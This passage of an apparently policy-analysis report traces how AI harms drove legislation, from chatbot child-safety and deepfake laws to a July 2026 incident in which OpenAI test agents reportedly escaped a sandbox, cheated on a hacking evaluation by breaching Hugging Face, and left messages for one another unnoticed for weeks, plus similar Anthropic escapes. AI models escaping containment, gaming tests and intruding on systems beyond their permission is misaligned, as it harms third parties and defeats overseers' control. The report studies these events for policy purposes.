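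Companies began changing their products before SB 243 took effect in January 2026. The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI* reports that Meta stopped its chatbots from discussing self-harm, suicide and eating disorders with teenagers, and that OpenAI introduced controls that let parents link their accounts to their children's. Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations in November 2025.

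Lawsuits against AI developers continued, and NPR had counted at least 75 by September 2026, many involving children. In one, the family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. Google replied that AI models are imperfect and that Gemini had referred him to a crisis hotline.

Eleven months after SB 243, California added a much stricter law that builds on it, SB 1119, or "Adam's Law". According to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, the legislature passed it by 39 votes to 0 and 64 to 4. The law requires companies to assess the risks of a companion chatbot before releasing it, alert parents to a credible threat of self-harm, limit the time children spend on it, and submit to independent audits. Companies are liable if they don't take reasonable measures against romantic roleplay, excessive flattery and emotional manipulation.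 In its analysis of the bill, the California Senate Judiciary Committee cited "several high-profile incidents" in which users had harmed themselves. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, and Newsom signed it on 10 September.

On 28 October New York went further and prohibited a dozen chatbot features for users under 18. These include suggesting that the chatbot is a real person with emotions and encouraging secrecy (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The law applies from 1 January 2027, which LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, notes gives companies little time to prepare.

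NPR reports that bills in Hawaii, Iowa, Oregon and Washington largely followed California's first law, SB 243, which consumer advocates consider friendly to the industry. Technology companies had a large part in drafting many of the states' bills, and some of those that became law in 2026 exempt most of the popular chatbots. The number of new laws therefore overstates how much changed.

Congress moved more slowly. In August a Senate committee advanced four proposals on children's online safety, some of them covering chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The proposals conflicted with a package the House had already passed, which several senators called "toothless".

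### Schoolgirls, Taylor Swift and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

People have used AI to put women's faces into pornography since at least late 2017, when the word "deepfake" came into use. The early victims were mostly actresses, and making the images took some skill. By 2023 anyone could make them with an app. That October, girls at high schools in Westfield, New Jersey, and Aledo, Texas, learned that boys had made fake nude pictures of them from ordinary photographs. Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old victim in Texas, and her mother spent months trying to get the pictures taken off Snapchat.

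In late January 2024 fake sexual images of Taylor Swift spread on the social network X, where one post drew more than 45 million views before X removed it. X briefly blocked searches for her name. The images of Swift made the problem famous, but the witnesses before Congress were the schoolgirls. Ted Cruz, Berry's Republican senator, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024. The Senate passed it that December, too late for the House to act, and passed it again in February 2025. The House approved it in April by 409 votes to 2 after Melania Trump, the president's wife, had campaigned for it, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

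About six years passed between late 2017 and the school cases and Swift images. The federal law came nearly 16 months after the Swift images. After six years without a federal law, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 8 chance of one in the next year and about a 16 percent chance within 16 months. The real chance was probably higher, because almost forty states had already passed laws against some form of online abuse, according to Orrick's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Becomes Law* (2025).

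The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. Platforms must also remove such images, and any duplicates, within 48 hours of a valid request. This rule directly addresses the Berrys' difficulty with Snapchat. Civil liberties groups objected that such a short deadline would lead platforms to delete lawful pictures without checking them.

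The Act's criminal provisions applied at once. The first conviction came in April 2026, according to Leodex's *TAKE IT DOWN Act becomes law*. Platforms had a year to prepare for the removal rule, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, began enforcing on 19 May 2026. McNees, a law firm, reports that the agency warned at least 15 companies a few days earlier. FTC (2026) guidance announced a website where people can report platforms that ignore their removal requests.

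### Grok

Around New Year 2026, X users found that Grok, the site's built-in chatbot, would alter photographs of real people on request. People used it to undress women and children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives an estimate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which a campaign group extrapolated from a sample.

X first blamed its users and warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. It then restricted the feature in steps over about two weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation in January. It could fine X £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). The European Commission opened its own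 investigation that month under the Digital Services Act, which makes large platforms assess and reduce the risks they create. The U.S. Senate passed a bill that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who made them.

The investigations started within weeks because regulators already had the powers they needed, but finishing them took much longer. Ofcom (2026) warned companies in September that they had only weeks left to put measures in place against illegal intimate images, and in October it was still publishing updates on the Grok case. An EU ban on "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary pictures of people into naked ones, took effect at the start of December. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed that ban or only needed to enforce its existing rules. She argues that X would have dealt with the risk before the scandal if the Digital Services Act had worked as intended.

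### Why these laws came quickly

| Event | Measure | Delay after the event |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | EU rules for general-purpose models, June 2024 | 18 months |
| Taylor Swift images, January 2024 | TAKE IT DOWN Act, May 2025 | nearly 16 months |
| Garcia's lawsuit, October 2024 | SB 243, October 2025 | nearly 12 months |
| The Raines' lawsuit, August 2025 | Adam's Law, September 2026 | just over 12 months |
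| Grok images, around New Year 2026 | EU ban on nudification tools, in effect December 2026 | 11 months at most |

Judged by these delays alone, victims made only a few months' difference. The EU already had a bill under negotiation when ChatGPT came out, which helped the AI Act pass somewhat as Garcia and the Raines helped California's laws pass. The contrast between events with and without victims is greater where no bill or treaty draft was close to adoption. ChatGPT led to no treaty, and no federal American law on the most advanced models had followed by late 2026.

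A named victim helps legislation pass because a parent or a teenager can testify, and few legislators want to vote against them. This partly explains the lopsided votes on SB 243 and the TAKE IT DOWN Act. A named product is also easier to blame. Doctors needed years to trace birth defects to thalidomide, but chatbot conversations leave a transcript. Nobody had to work out which company's system had written to Juliana, although it is much harder to determine how far it contributed to her death.

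Having existing law to build on may matter most. Legislators who wanted to deal with sexual deepfakes could extend rules on real intimate images, and chatbots fell under familiar ideas of consumer protection and dangerous products. The fastest response came after New Hampshire voters received calls in a cloned version of President Biden's voice in January 2024. Federal regulators ruled 18 days later that a 1991 law on automated calls already covered AI voices.

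These advantages aren't enough, since American school shootings also have named victims, named products and plenty of existing law. Chatbot and deepfake laws faced little organised opposition by comparison. Like the 1963 hotline, the first measures threatened nobody's main interests. Both parties wanted to protect children, and companies could accept disclosures, crisis referrals and removal requests. OpenAI praised both of California's laws.

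Critics say that legislating quickly has also led to some poor drafting. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for a think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills and describes a "legislative reflex". She argues that many of the bills copy measures that had already failed on social media, such as age checks and blanket bans. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, quoted by Levy, points out that New York's law leaves several of its prohibited categories vague.

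### Whether such laws help with larger dangers

People who worry about more capable AI object instead that a reminder to take a break every three hours does nothing about a system that could help someone build a weapon or act against its operators' wishes. Lawmakers regulate the harm they can see, and may then feel that they have dealt with AI. The partial test ban had a similar effect on the campaign against nuclear testing, and Congress spent time on Love Canal that it needed for the oil spill bill.

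Events in Washington partly support this objection. In June 2026, a year after the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the main federal proposal on catastrophic AI risks was still a discussion draft. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), the draft would require AI developers with revenues above $500 million to publish safety frameworks, report accidents and submit to audits. It would also bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Opponents said that the draft would sacrifice state laws on child safety. Efforts to address catastrophic risks and child safety were therefore competing, at least in part.

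The usual reply is that governments learn to regulate through practice. The Option Space recommends using each small incident to build the capacity to respond, test how well authorities coordinate, and prepare measures for quick use in a larger crisis. The nuclear industry offers a precedent. American companies set up a system of inspections after Three Mile Island, and operators elsewhere copied it after Chernobyl.

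Adam's Law gives this reply some support. It requires risk assessments before release, incident reports and independent audits, which are also the main tools proposed for the most advanced models, and California's attorney general will now get practice in using them. But these chatbot rules may have been modeled on proposals for advanced models. A list from the California governor's office (2025) shows that Newsom signed SB 53, a law on large AI developers, before SB 243. SB 53 was not a response to harm to victims, and chatbot regulation cannot have led to it. Officials who check whether a chatbot flatters children will also learn little about testing whether a powerful system is under control.

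The lawsuits that eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI on 14 October 2026 are better evidence. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the suits mainly accuse the company of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. But they also raise "rogue" agents, AI systems that act on their own against a user's intentions, and cite OpenAI's admissions about its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Iowa added a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Within three months of the attack, state lawyers were thus using consumer protection law, which they had already been applying to social media and chatbots, against a more dangerous kind of failure. A developer that described the danger frankly and released the system anyway would be harder to sue on these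 grounds, because it would not have promised safety.

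## The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing got out of their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Eight states cited the attack in their October lawsuits. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), an article from the think tank CNAS, calls it the first publicly known incident of its kind and stresses that no human directed it. Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face repaired the damage within days. By the end of November, members of Congress had introduced several bills on runaway AI, but Congress had passed none.

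### Who noticed the intrusion

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It gave them a set of very hard problems, kept them off the internet, and switched off some of the safeguards that normally make a model refuse such work. Some of the models looked for the answers instead of solving the problems. OpenAI (2026) reported on 21 July that these models had guessed Hugging Face might hold the solutions and had broken into its production database to get them. An unreleased research model did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol, widely available since 9 July, also took part.

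Hugging Face found the intruder without OpenAI's help. Its monitoring system flagged the activity, and its staff shut the intruder out, told law enforcement and announced the breach on 16 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 recorded events and unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign that the intruder had altered its public models. It knew that an AI agent had carried out the attack but did not know whose it was. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* noted that the company had not publicly blamed anyone.

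Three days after that announcement, on 19 July, a security alert at OpenAI led investigators to the agents, and on 20 July they linked the agents to Hugging Face (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, August 2026). They made the connection when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials that OpenAI had found, and Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them (Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026). OpenAI told the public on 21 July. Its agents had entered Hugging Face's systems by 11 July, so OpenAI learned of the intrusion more than a week after it began.

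OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Staff treated this as a security fault, repaired the service and restarted the tests. The people in charge of the repair did not know what the messages meant. Similarly, before the Three Mile Island accident, engineers at Babcock and Wilcox understood the danger from an earlier incident at Davis-Besse but never warned the people who operated the reactors.

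The attack fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event fairly well. It was sudden and the first of its kind, and the public learned of OpenAI's role a day after the company did. It fits the criterion of harm to a particular place or community less well, since few people outside the software industry had any connection with Hugging Face. Like the missile crisis, it was mainly a near miss.

The delay before the attack was either several years or about three months, depending on which warning counts as the first credible one. Researchers had warned for years that AI systems might act against their operators' wishes, and Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, write that officials often dismissed this as hypothetical. A more specific warning came only in April 2026. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI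 Law* describes a test in which a researcher asked an early version of Mythos, an Anthropic model, to escape from a sealed system and send a message. It did so and then reached the wider internet on its own.

### Similar cases at other companies

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own records. It found that several Claude models had reached the internet from supposedly sealed environments and broken into three organisations, the earliest in April, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. One model had tried to access money without permission. A later newsletter from the Center reports that Meta found similar cases and that Britain's AI Security Institute caught agents acting against real people and organisations during tests.

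OpenAI's agents had also attacked a second company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In October, Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* cited an estimate of tens of thousands of incidents across the industry, which must include many trivial ones.

These disclosures probably contributed more to the political response than the damage at Hugging Face did. Kingdon thought that an event matters more when it comes soon after a similar one, because people are then less able to dismiss it as a fluke. A single breach could have resulted from one company's carelessness, but three competitors had now reported the same kind of failure within weeks.

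### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the intrusion. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* pointed out that the draft Lieu posted is dated 13 July. That was three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI's admission. Jones had similarly introduced the oil spill bill eight days before the Exxon Valdez ran aground.

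Tom's Hardware reports that the sponsors, Lieu and Moran, cited an earlier event as well as the Hugging Face attack. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone until the start of July. The government had in effect used export law as an improvised kill switch, and the bill would have given it a proper procedure. The attack therefore publicized a proposal that probably had other origins.

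The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would cover systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, if the company offering them earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop its system, cut off users and shut the system down. It would also have to report any "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. If the department decided that an incident had occurred, it could order the company to take measures up to a full shutdown. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stand in the meantime. Defying an order could cost the company $20 million a day, and other violations $2 million a day.

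The bill lists four kinds of covered incident:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage
- concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, meaning that a system pursues a goal nobody intended

The last of these describes what happened in July. But the definition applies only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack on Hugging Face began inside a structured test. Tom's Hardware concluded that an identical event would apparently not trigger the emergency power.

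A lawyer could argue otherwise, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and the models were no longer in one when they reached Hugging Face. But the bill does not define "other structured testing". It also covers only companies that offer the technology to others, and nobody outside OpenAI could use the model that did most of the damage. Exempting tests has a purpose, since a company that had to report every alarming result might run fewer of them. As drafted, though, the exemption could excuse a company whose test spread to someone else's computers.

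The bill is also a poor match for the failure because OpenAI was able to stop its agents and began doing so the day its alarm went off. It had let them run for weeks because nobody had understood what they were doing. Bill Gates made a related objection to the whole idea, arguing that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist being shut down, so lawmakers should require monitoring instead (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). The Hugging Face attack supports his case for monitoring more than his claim about what AI systems cannot yet do, since the agents did take over other companies' machines.

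Another House bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, addresses the problem more directly. It would have a federal agency write standards for tracking AI agents, identifying who built them and monitoring them as they work. However, a bill can pass even if it fits the problem poorly, as the 1962 drug law did.

### The other federal bills

At about the same time, the June discussion draft on catastrophic AI risks became a bill, the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to the Center for AI Safety, it would let the government suspend the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Because this power covers internal use, it could apply to an unreleased model like the one that attacked Hugging Face, although a breach that exposed a few datasets would hardly count as catastrophic.

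The dispute over the FRONTIER Act is about whether it should pre-empt state law. As introduced, it would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu will not accept federal rules that prevent states from setting stricter ones. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would preserve state laws stricter than the federal ones, but no bill text had followed by the end of the month. Disagreement over pre-emption also held up the oil spill law for fourteen years.

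Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required developers to build in a way for people to shut their systems down. He tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips debate but fails if one senator objects. Rand Paul, another Republican, objected on 16 September (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI 'kill switch' bill killed by Rand Paul*).

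Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, also had a safety bill, and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of the three proposals. Eight weeks after OpenAI's admission, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged that the chance to act before the November elections was "essentially shut".

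Representatives Greg Casar and Doris Matsui led a group of House members in writing to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Casar asked the Speaker to schedule hearings with AI executives. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in the same week that a departing Anthropic researcher warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to the Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face*.

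In an executive order in early June, the White House had already invited companies to give the government access to new models for 30 days before release, and had ruled out compulsory licensing. Officials briefed the companies on the scheme's details on 4 August but did not publish them. This kind of review would probably not have prevented the attack. The government had discussed GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards with OpenAI before the model's wide release on 9 July, but those safeguards protected the public version, and OpenAI ran its hacking tests with weaker ones. CNAS therefore wants the reviews to cover models that companies use only internally.

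In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, told Newsweek that people had called the election the "AI election", citing his group's own polling. President Trump had said beforehand that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. Giella still counts AI among the few subjects the parties might work together on.

On 18 November House Democrats elected Lieu to chair their caucus, their fourth-highest post. He wants to pass the Kill Switch Act before the new Congress meets in January, but in late November it was still in the Homeland Security Committee. If it has not passed by January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again, as Jones and his colleagues did with the oil spill bill in one Congress after another.

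### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 had signed by the next day. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists among them the chief executive of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The statement asks the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal means of slowing AI development, but does not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause but did not want a pause itself.

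The signers' main worry is that AI systems will take over designing their successors, and that progress will then be too fast for anyone to check. This worry predates the attack, and Anthropic had already called on 4 June for a coordinated way to pause. But the attack gave the idea of a pause more force inside the companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that OpenAI had paused its own training because of it. He also said OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording.

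The signers argue that no company can slow down alone, because its competitors would overtake it. DuPont reasoned similarly in 1986, when it preferred a treaty that also bound European producers over American rules that bound only itself. But DuPont had substitutes to sell at a higher price, while an AI company that slows down has nothing comparable to sell in place of a better model. According to Axios, roughly 40 percent of the American stock market is tied to AI. The companies' support for limits may therefore weaken once someone proposes a specific one.

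State legislators have taken up the same idea. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (3 September 2026), the lead sponsors of the New York, Illinois and California laws on advanced AI called on the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement among themselves, with outsiders checking compliance. They said they still wanted government action, but expected AI to advance faster than governments could move.

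### The state investigations

State attorneys general moved faster than Congress because they already had powers to use. On 3 August, fifteen of them, mostly from conservative states, wrote to OpenAI telling it to preserve its records, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop the tests that had led to the breach until it could show that the tests were safe. They suspected violations of consumer protection and data privacy law.

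The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* wrongly states that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model. The model was unreleased, and existing rules cover the danger of such models less than any other part of the case. California's 2025 law on large AI developers, for example, did not oblige OpenAI to report the attack.

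Alabama issued a subpoena on 20 August and California on 30 September. Eight states sued in October, mainly over harm to children. On 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI's admission, California sued over the Hugging Face attack itself. The complaint, summarised in Smalley (2026), *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, alleges that OpenAI told the state of more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of agents during testing, then refused to give details. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack and misled the public about its safeguards.

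OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and warned the organisations affected. It said the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had found. The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta partly support this defence, but they don't rebut the charge that OpenAI overlooked its own warnings.

California's suit goes further than the October ones by accusing OpenAI of creating a public nuisance as well as of deception. The nuisance claim does not depend on what OpenAI promised anyone, so a developer might face it even after describing the danger frankly. The penalties are small, however. At $2,500 per violation, 80 violations would cost $200,000, unless the court counts them differently. A court order to change the tests would matter much more. Dempsey, a lecturer in cybersecurity law, suspects that much of the activity since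 July is "churn" but thinks some of it could have real effect.

### What people thought the attack meant

After September 11, supporters of nearly every existing security proposal presented it as the answer to the attacks. Something similar happened after the attack on Hugging Face.

Many specialists called the attack a warning shot. CNAS described a shift "from theory to reality" and asked the US government for more research on controlling AI, oversight of internal models, better reporting and more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's small team of AI testers. In August, OpenAI called the attack a warning shot for the company and "for the world". The term fits as it is commonly used in AI debates, because the attack did little damage but made a larger loss of control easier to believe in. It did not show that such a loss was close, since the agents were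 trying to cheat on a test and Hugging Face stopped them with its own staff and software.

Others were suspicious of the companies' motives. Kahn and Forlini point out that a developer's warning about its own model, such as "Our model is so powerful it hacked a company on its own", is also an advertisement. Jake Williams, a cybersecurity researcher, dismissed OpenAI's claim that the test environment had been highly isolated as "either a cop out or a marketing strategy". He suspected an ordinary failure of control in a laboratory.

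The order of events suggests that the episode was not mere publicity. Hugging Face had found the attack, reported it to law enforcement and described it in public before anyone knew that OpenAI was responsible. OpenAI also had to admit that it had missed its agents' activity for weeks, which reflects badly on the company. Williams's suspicion that OpenAI was simply careless is harder to dismiss, and California makes much the same argument in its complaint. But carelessness does not make the event less alarming, since other developers can be careless too. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic complained that few people seemed ready to accept the implications.

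Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said in a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) that AI safety would not come from "any single company working in secret" but from wide access to AI for defenders. This conclusion suited his company, which distributes open models. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI asked for new regulation at the time.

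Delangue had a practical reason for his view. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with the leading commercial models, the models refused because their safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model they could run on their own machines. Within two weeks, Nvidia, SpaceX, Microsoft and others had launched a safety initiative built on open models, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia, SpaceX, Microsoft launch AI safety initiative as OpenAI cyberattack fallout continues*. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University argued that the United States needed open models as good as China's so that its companies would not depend on Chinese ones in an emergency.

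The attack supports restricting open models as well as it supports promoting them. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to soon be as capable as those used in the attack, and nobody can withdraw an open model once people have copied it. Robert Trager of Oxford University thought governments were more likely to restrict open models than to promote them. He said they would then have to help defend the organisations they had left without tools: "Disarming people creates an obligation to defend them."

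Breaking into computers is already a crime, so some people see less need for a new law. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same, Americans would call it espionage and probably expect an indictment. But the federal computer crime law punishes people who break in knowingly or intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI had told the models to attack Hugging Face. The state lawsuits are a better test of whether existing law is enough, and no court has ruled on them yet.

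### The pace of lawmaking and the five conditions

OpenAI reacted to the attack within weeks. It locked away the research model, delayed some training, and on 7 August paused internal uses of its next model, Astra, that did not meet stricter security standards. It still released GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November, a little over four months after GPT-5.6 Sol became widely available. If Congress took 17 months to act, as it did after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, a law would pass in December 2027. OpenAI would have time for about four releases at that interval in those 17 months.

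The Kill Switch Act partly allows for this by requiring the Department of Homeland Security to update the definitions of covered companies and systems each year, much as the Montreal Protocol let members tighten its timetable without negotiating a new treaty. But the exemption for testing is in the bill's definition of an incident, which the department could not change this way.

On 5 December, 137 days after OpenAI's admission, it is too soon to call the attack a focusing event that failed. Congress passed the 1962 drug law 87 days after the Washington Post's story, but the hotline took 241 days and most of the other measures took longer. A law might also come for other reasons. When OpenAI disclosed the attack, three full years had passed since ChatGPT's release without a federal law on the most advanced models, so Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 5 chance of one in a given year and about a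 27 percent chance within 17 months. The change of majority in Congress probably raises that. A federal law by the end of 2027 would therefore be fairly weak evidence that the attack had caused it.

Rating the attack on The Option Space's five conditions avoids one problem with the historical cases, because nobody yet knows the outcome.

| Condition | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clear attribution | yes | OpenAI admitted responsibility five days after Hugging Face's announcement |
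| Ready solution | partly | bills existed, but the main one exempts structured testing |
| Body able to act | partly | states can sue, but no federal agency regulates AI development |
| Harm reaches deciders | partly | the attack hit an American company but injured nobody |
| Alignment before | no | the White House opposed compulsory rules, and Congress had not agreed on any |
| Alignment after | partly | the main House bills have sponsors from both parties, but state pre-emption divides them |

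Among the earlier cases, Three Mile Island has the ratings most similar to this attack's. Congress did little after that accident, but the regulator and the industry made changes.

AI has no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. CNAS puts the Center for AI Standards and Innovation's budget at about $10 million a year, compared with roughly $88 million for its British counterpart. The industry has begun to act anyway. Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed with Amodei's plan to manage the risks, and Altman promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Power companies made similar promises in 1979, but the commission could shut down the plants of companies that broke them.

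## Whether more dangerous AI failures would be vivid and traceable in time

The attack on Hugging Face was easy to trace because OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible. It also hurt nobody, which may be one reason Congress had passed no law in response by early December. A more dangerous AI failure would frighten more people, but investigators might struggle to show that AI had caused it, or succeed only after it was too late to prevent something worse.

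### Eight criteria for a warning shot

Some people who want governments to halt the development of more capable AI judge possible warning shots by eight criteria. They fear that superintelligence would kill everyone, so they consider a warning shot successful only if it leads governments to prevent that.

- Likely: the event has a realistic chance of happening.
- Timely: governments can still prevent something worse.
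- Visceral: it makes a strong impression.
- Sudden: people don't have time to get used to it.
- Unexpected: it makes people reconsider what they believed.
- Attribution: the public blames AI, rightly or wrongly.
- Backlash: people turn against further AI development.
- Response available: a workable proposal exists, with well-placed people to argue for it.

Several of these factors match what the historical cases suggested. A visceral event is a vivid one, and an available response is a ready solution. Thalidomide caused a backlash that made Americans want tighter control of drugs, whereas Sputnik made them want more rockets. Timeliness is a harder test for AI than for oil tankers. Congress could learn from one spill and reduce the chance of the next, but nobody could pass a law after a superintelligent system had taken control.

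If an event had to meet all eight criteria to prompt action, few events would. An event with an independent 80 percent chance of meeting each one would meet all eight only about 17 percent of the time (0.8^8). But the ozone hole had been deepening for years, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had proved what caused the hole. An event can evidently fall short on suddenness and attribution and still contribute to a treaty. The criteria are more useful as a list of reasons an alarming event might not lead to action.

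### An AI-assisted pandemic

In the most familiar scenario, AI helps a terrorist or a reckless scientist make a dangerous virus. The people who proposed the criteria think such a pandemic would easily count as visceral, sudden and unexpected, but its suddenness is less certain. COVID-19 was too gradual to fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event, and an engineered virus might also spread for weeks before anyone knew it was unusual.

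They have a better case that attribution would fail. Investigators would need to find out where the virus came from and whether AI had made a real difference to the people who created it. Nobody has settled the origin of COVID-19, and historians still disagree about where the 1918 influenza began. A virus designed with AI might not carry any sign of it.

The developer's records might show what happened if the attacker used a model that runs on the developer's computers. But developers may keep only the conversations that their safeguards flag as dangerous, and safeguards that failed to stop an attacker may also have failed to flag him. The developer would also have a strong reason to keep quiet about its model's role. An attacker could split his questions among several accounts and models, or run an open model on his own machine, which would leave no record with anyone else.

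These obstacles matter less if the police catch the terrorist. Investigators examined Juliana's phone and found what Character.AI's chatbots had written to her, and a terrorist's computer could hold similar evidence. Finding the terrorist can take years, though. The FBI took until 2008 to name the scientist it held responsible for the 2001 anthrax letters.

Even if a disaster were traced to AI, people might not turn against the technology. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how AI companies might react if a terrorist used their technology to make a biological weapon. In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. The companies might argue that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they had to hurry to build a better defence against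 pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked a model into helping, the companies might argue that a more intelligent model would have seen through the trick.

The page compares this with gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more lethal or contagious to study them. Few researchers do such work, and the possibility that a laboratory leak had killed millions seemed reason enough to ban the riskiest experiments. Yet in August 2025 the research was still going on around the world, with little restraint beyond a move by the American government to stop funding it. According to the page, this was partly because the subject had become more politicised. Before the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, the largest CFC producer had come to support controls.

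A severe pandemic would occupy governments for a year or more, while AI companies might lose very little time. The most readily available responses would also target pandemics rather than AI. For example, governments could require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check what their customers order, which would make another attack harder but would not affect AI development.

### An attack on infrastructure

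An attack on electricity, fuel, water or banking could disrupt millions of lives within hours, and attackers have already disrupted electricity and fuel supplies without AI. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. In 2021 criminals broke into the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the southeastern United States, and the company stopped the pipeline and paid a ransom of $4.4 million. The hackers had not touched the pipeline's controls, but drivers queued for petrol and the White House intervened. The Ukrainian attack was more sophisticated and did more damage to equipment, yet few people outside the security industry remember it. Public attention seems to depend more on how an attack affects ordinary people than on how it was carried out.

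AI has since done most of the work in several serious intrusions that few people noticed. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, lists them:

- In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used Claude to automate 80 to 90 percent of its work. The story reached front pages, but within a month the sense of urgency had gone. Congress held a hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing.
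- Between December 2025 and February 2026 somebody used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies, including the tax and elections authorities, and stole hundreds of millions of records.
- During an intrusion at a Mexican water utility, Claude identified the systems that control the physical equipment and worked out a possible way in, although the attackers had not planned to target them.
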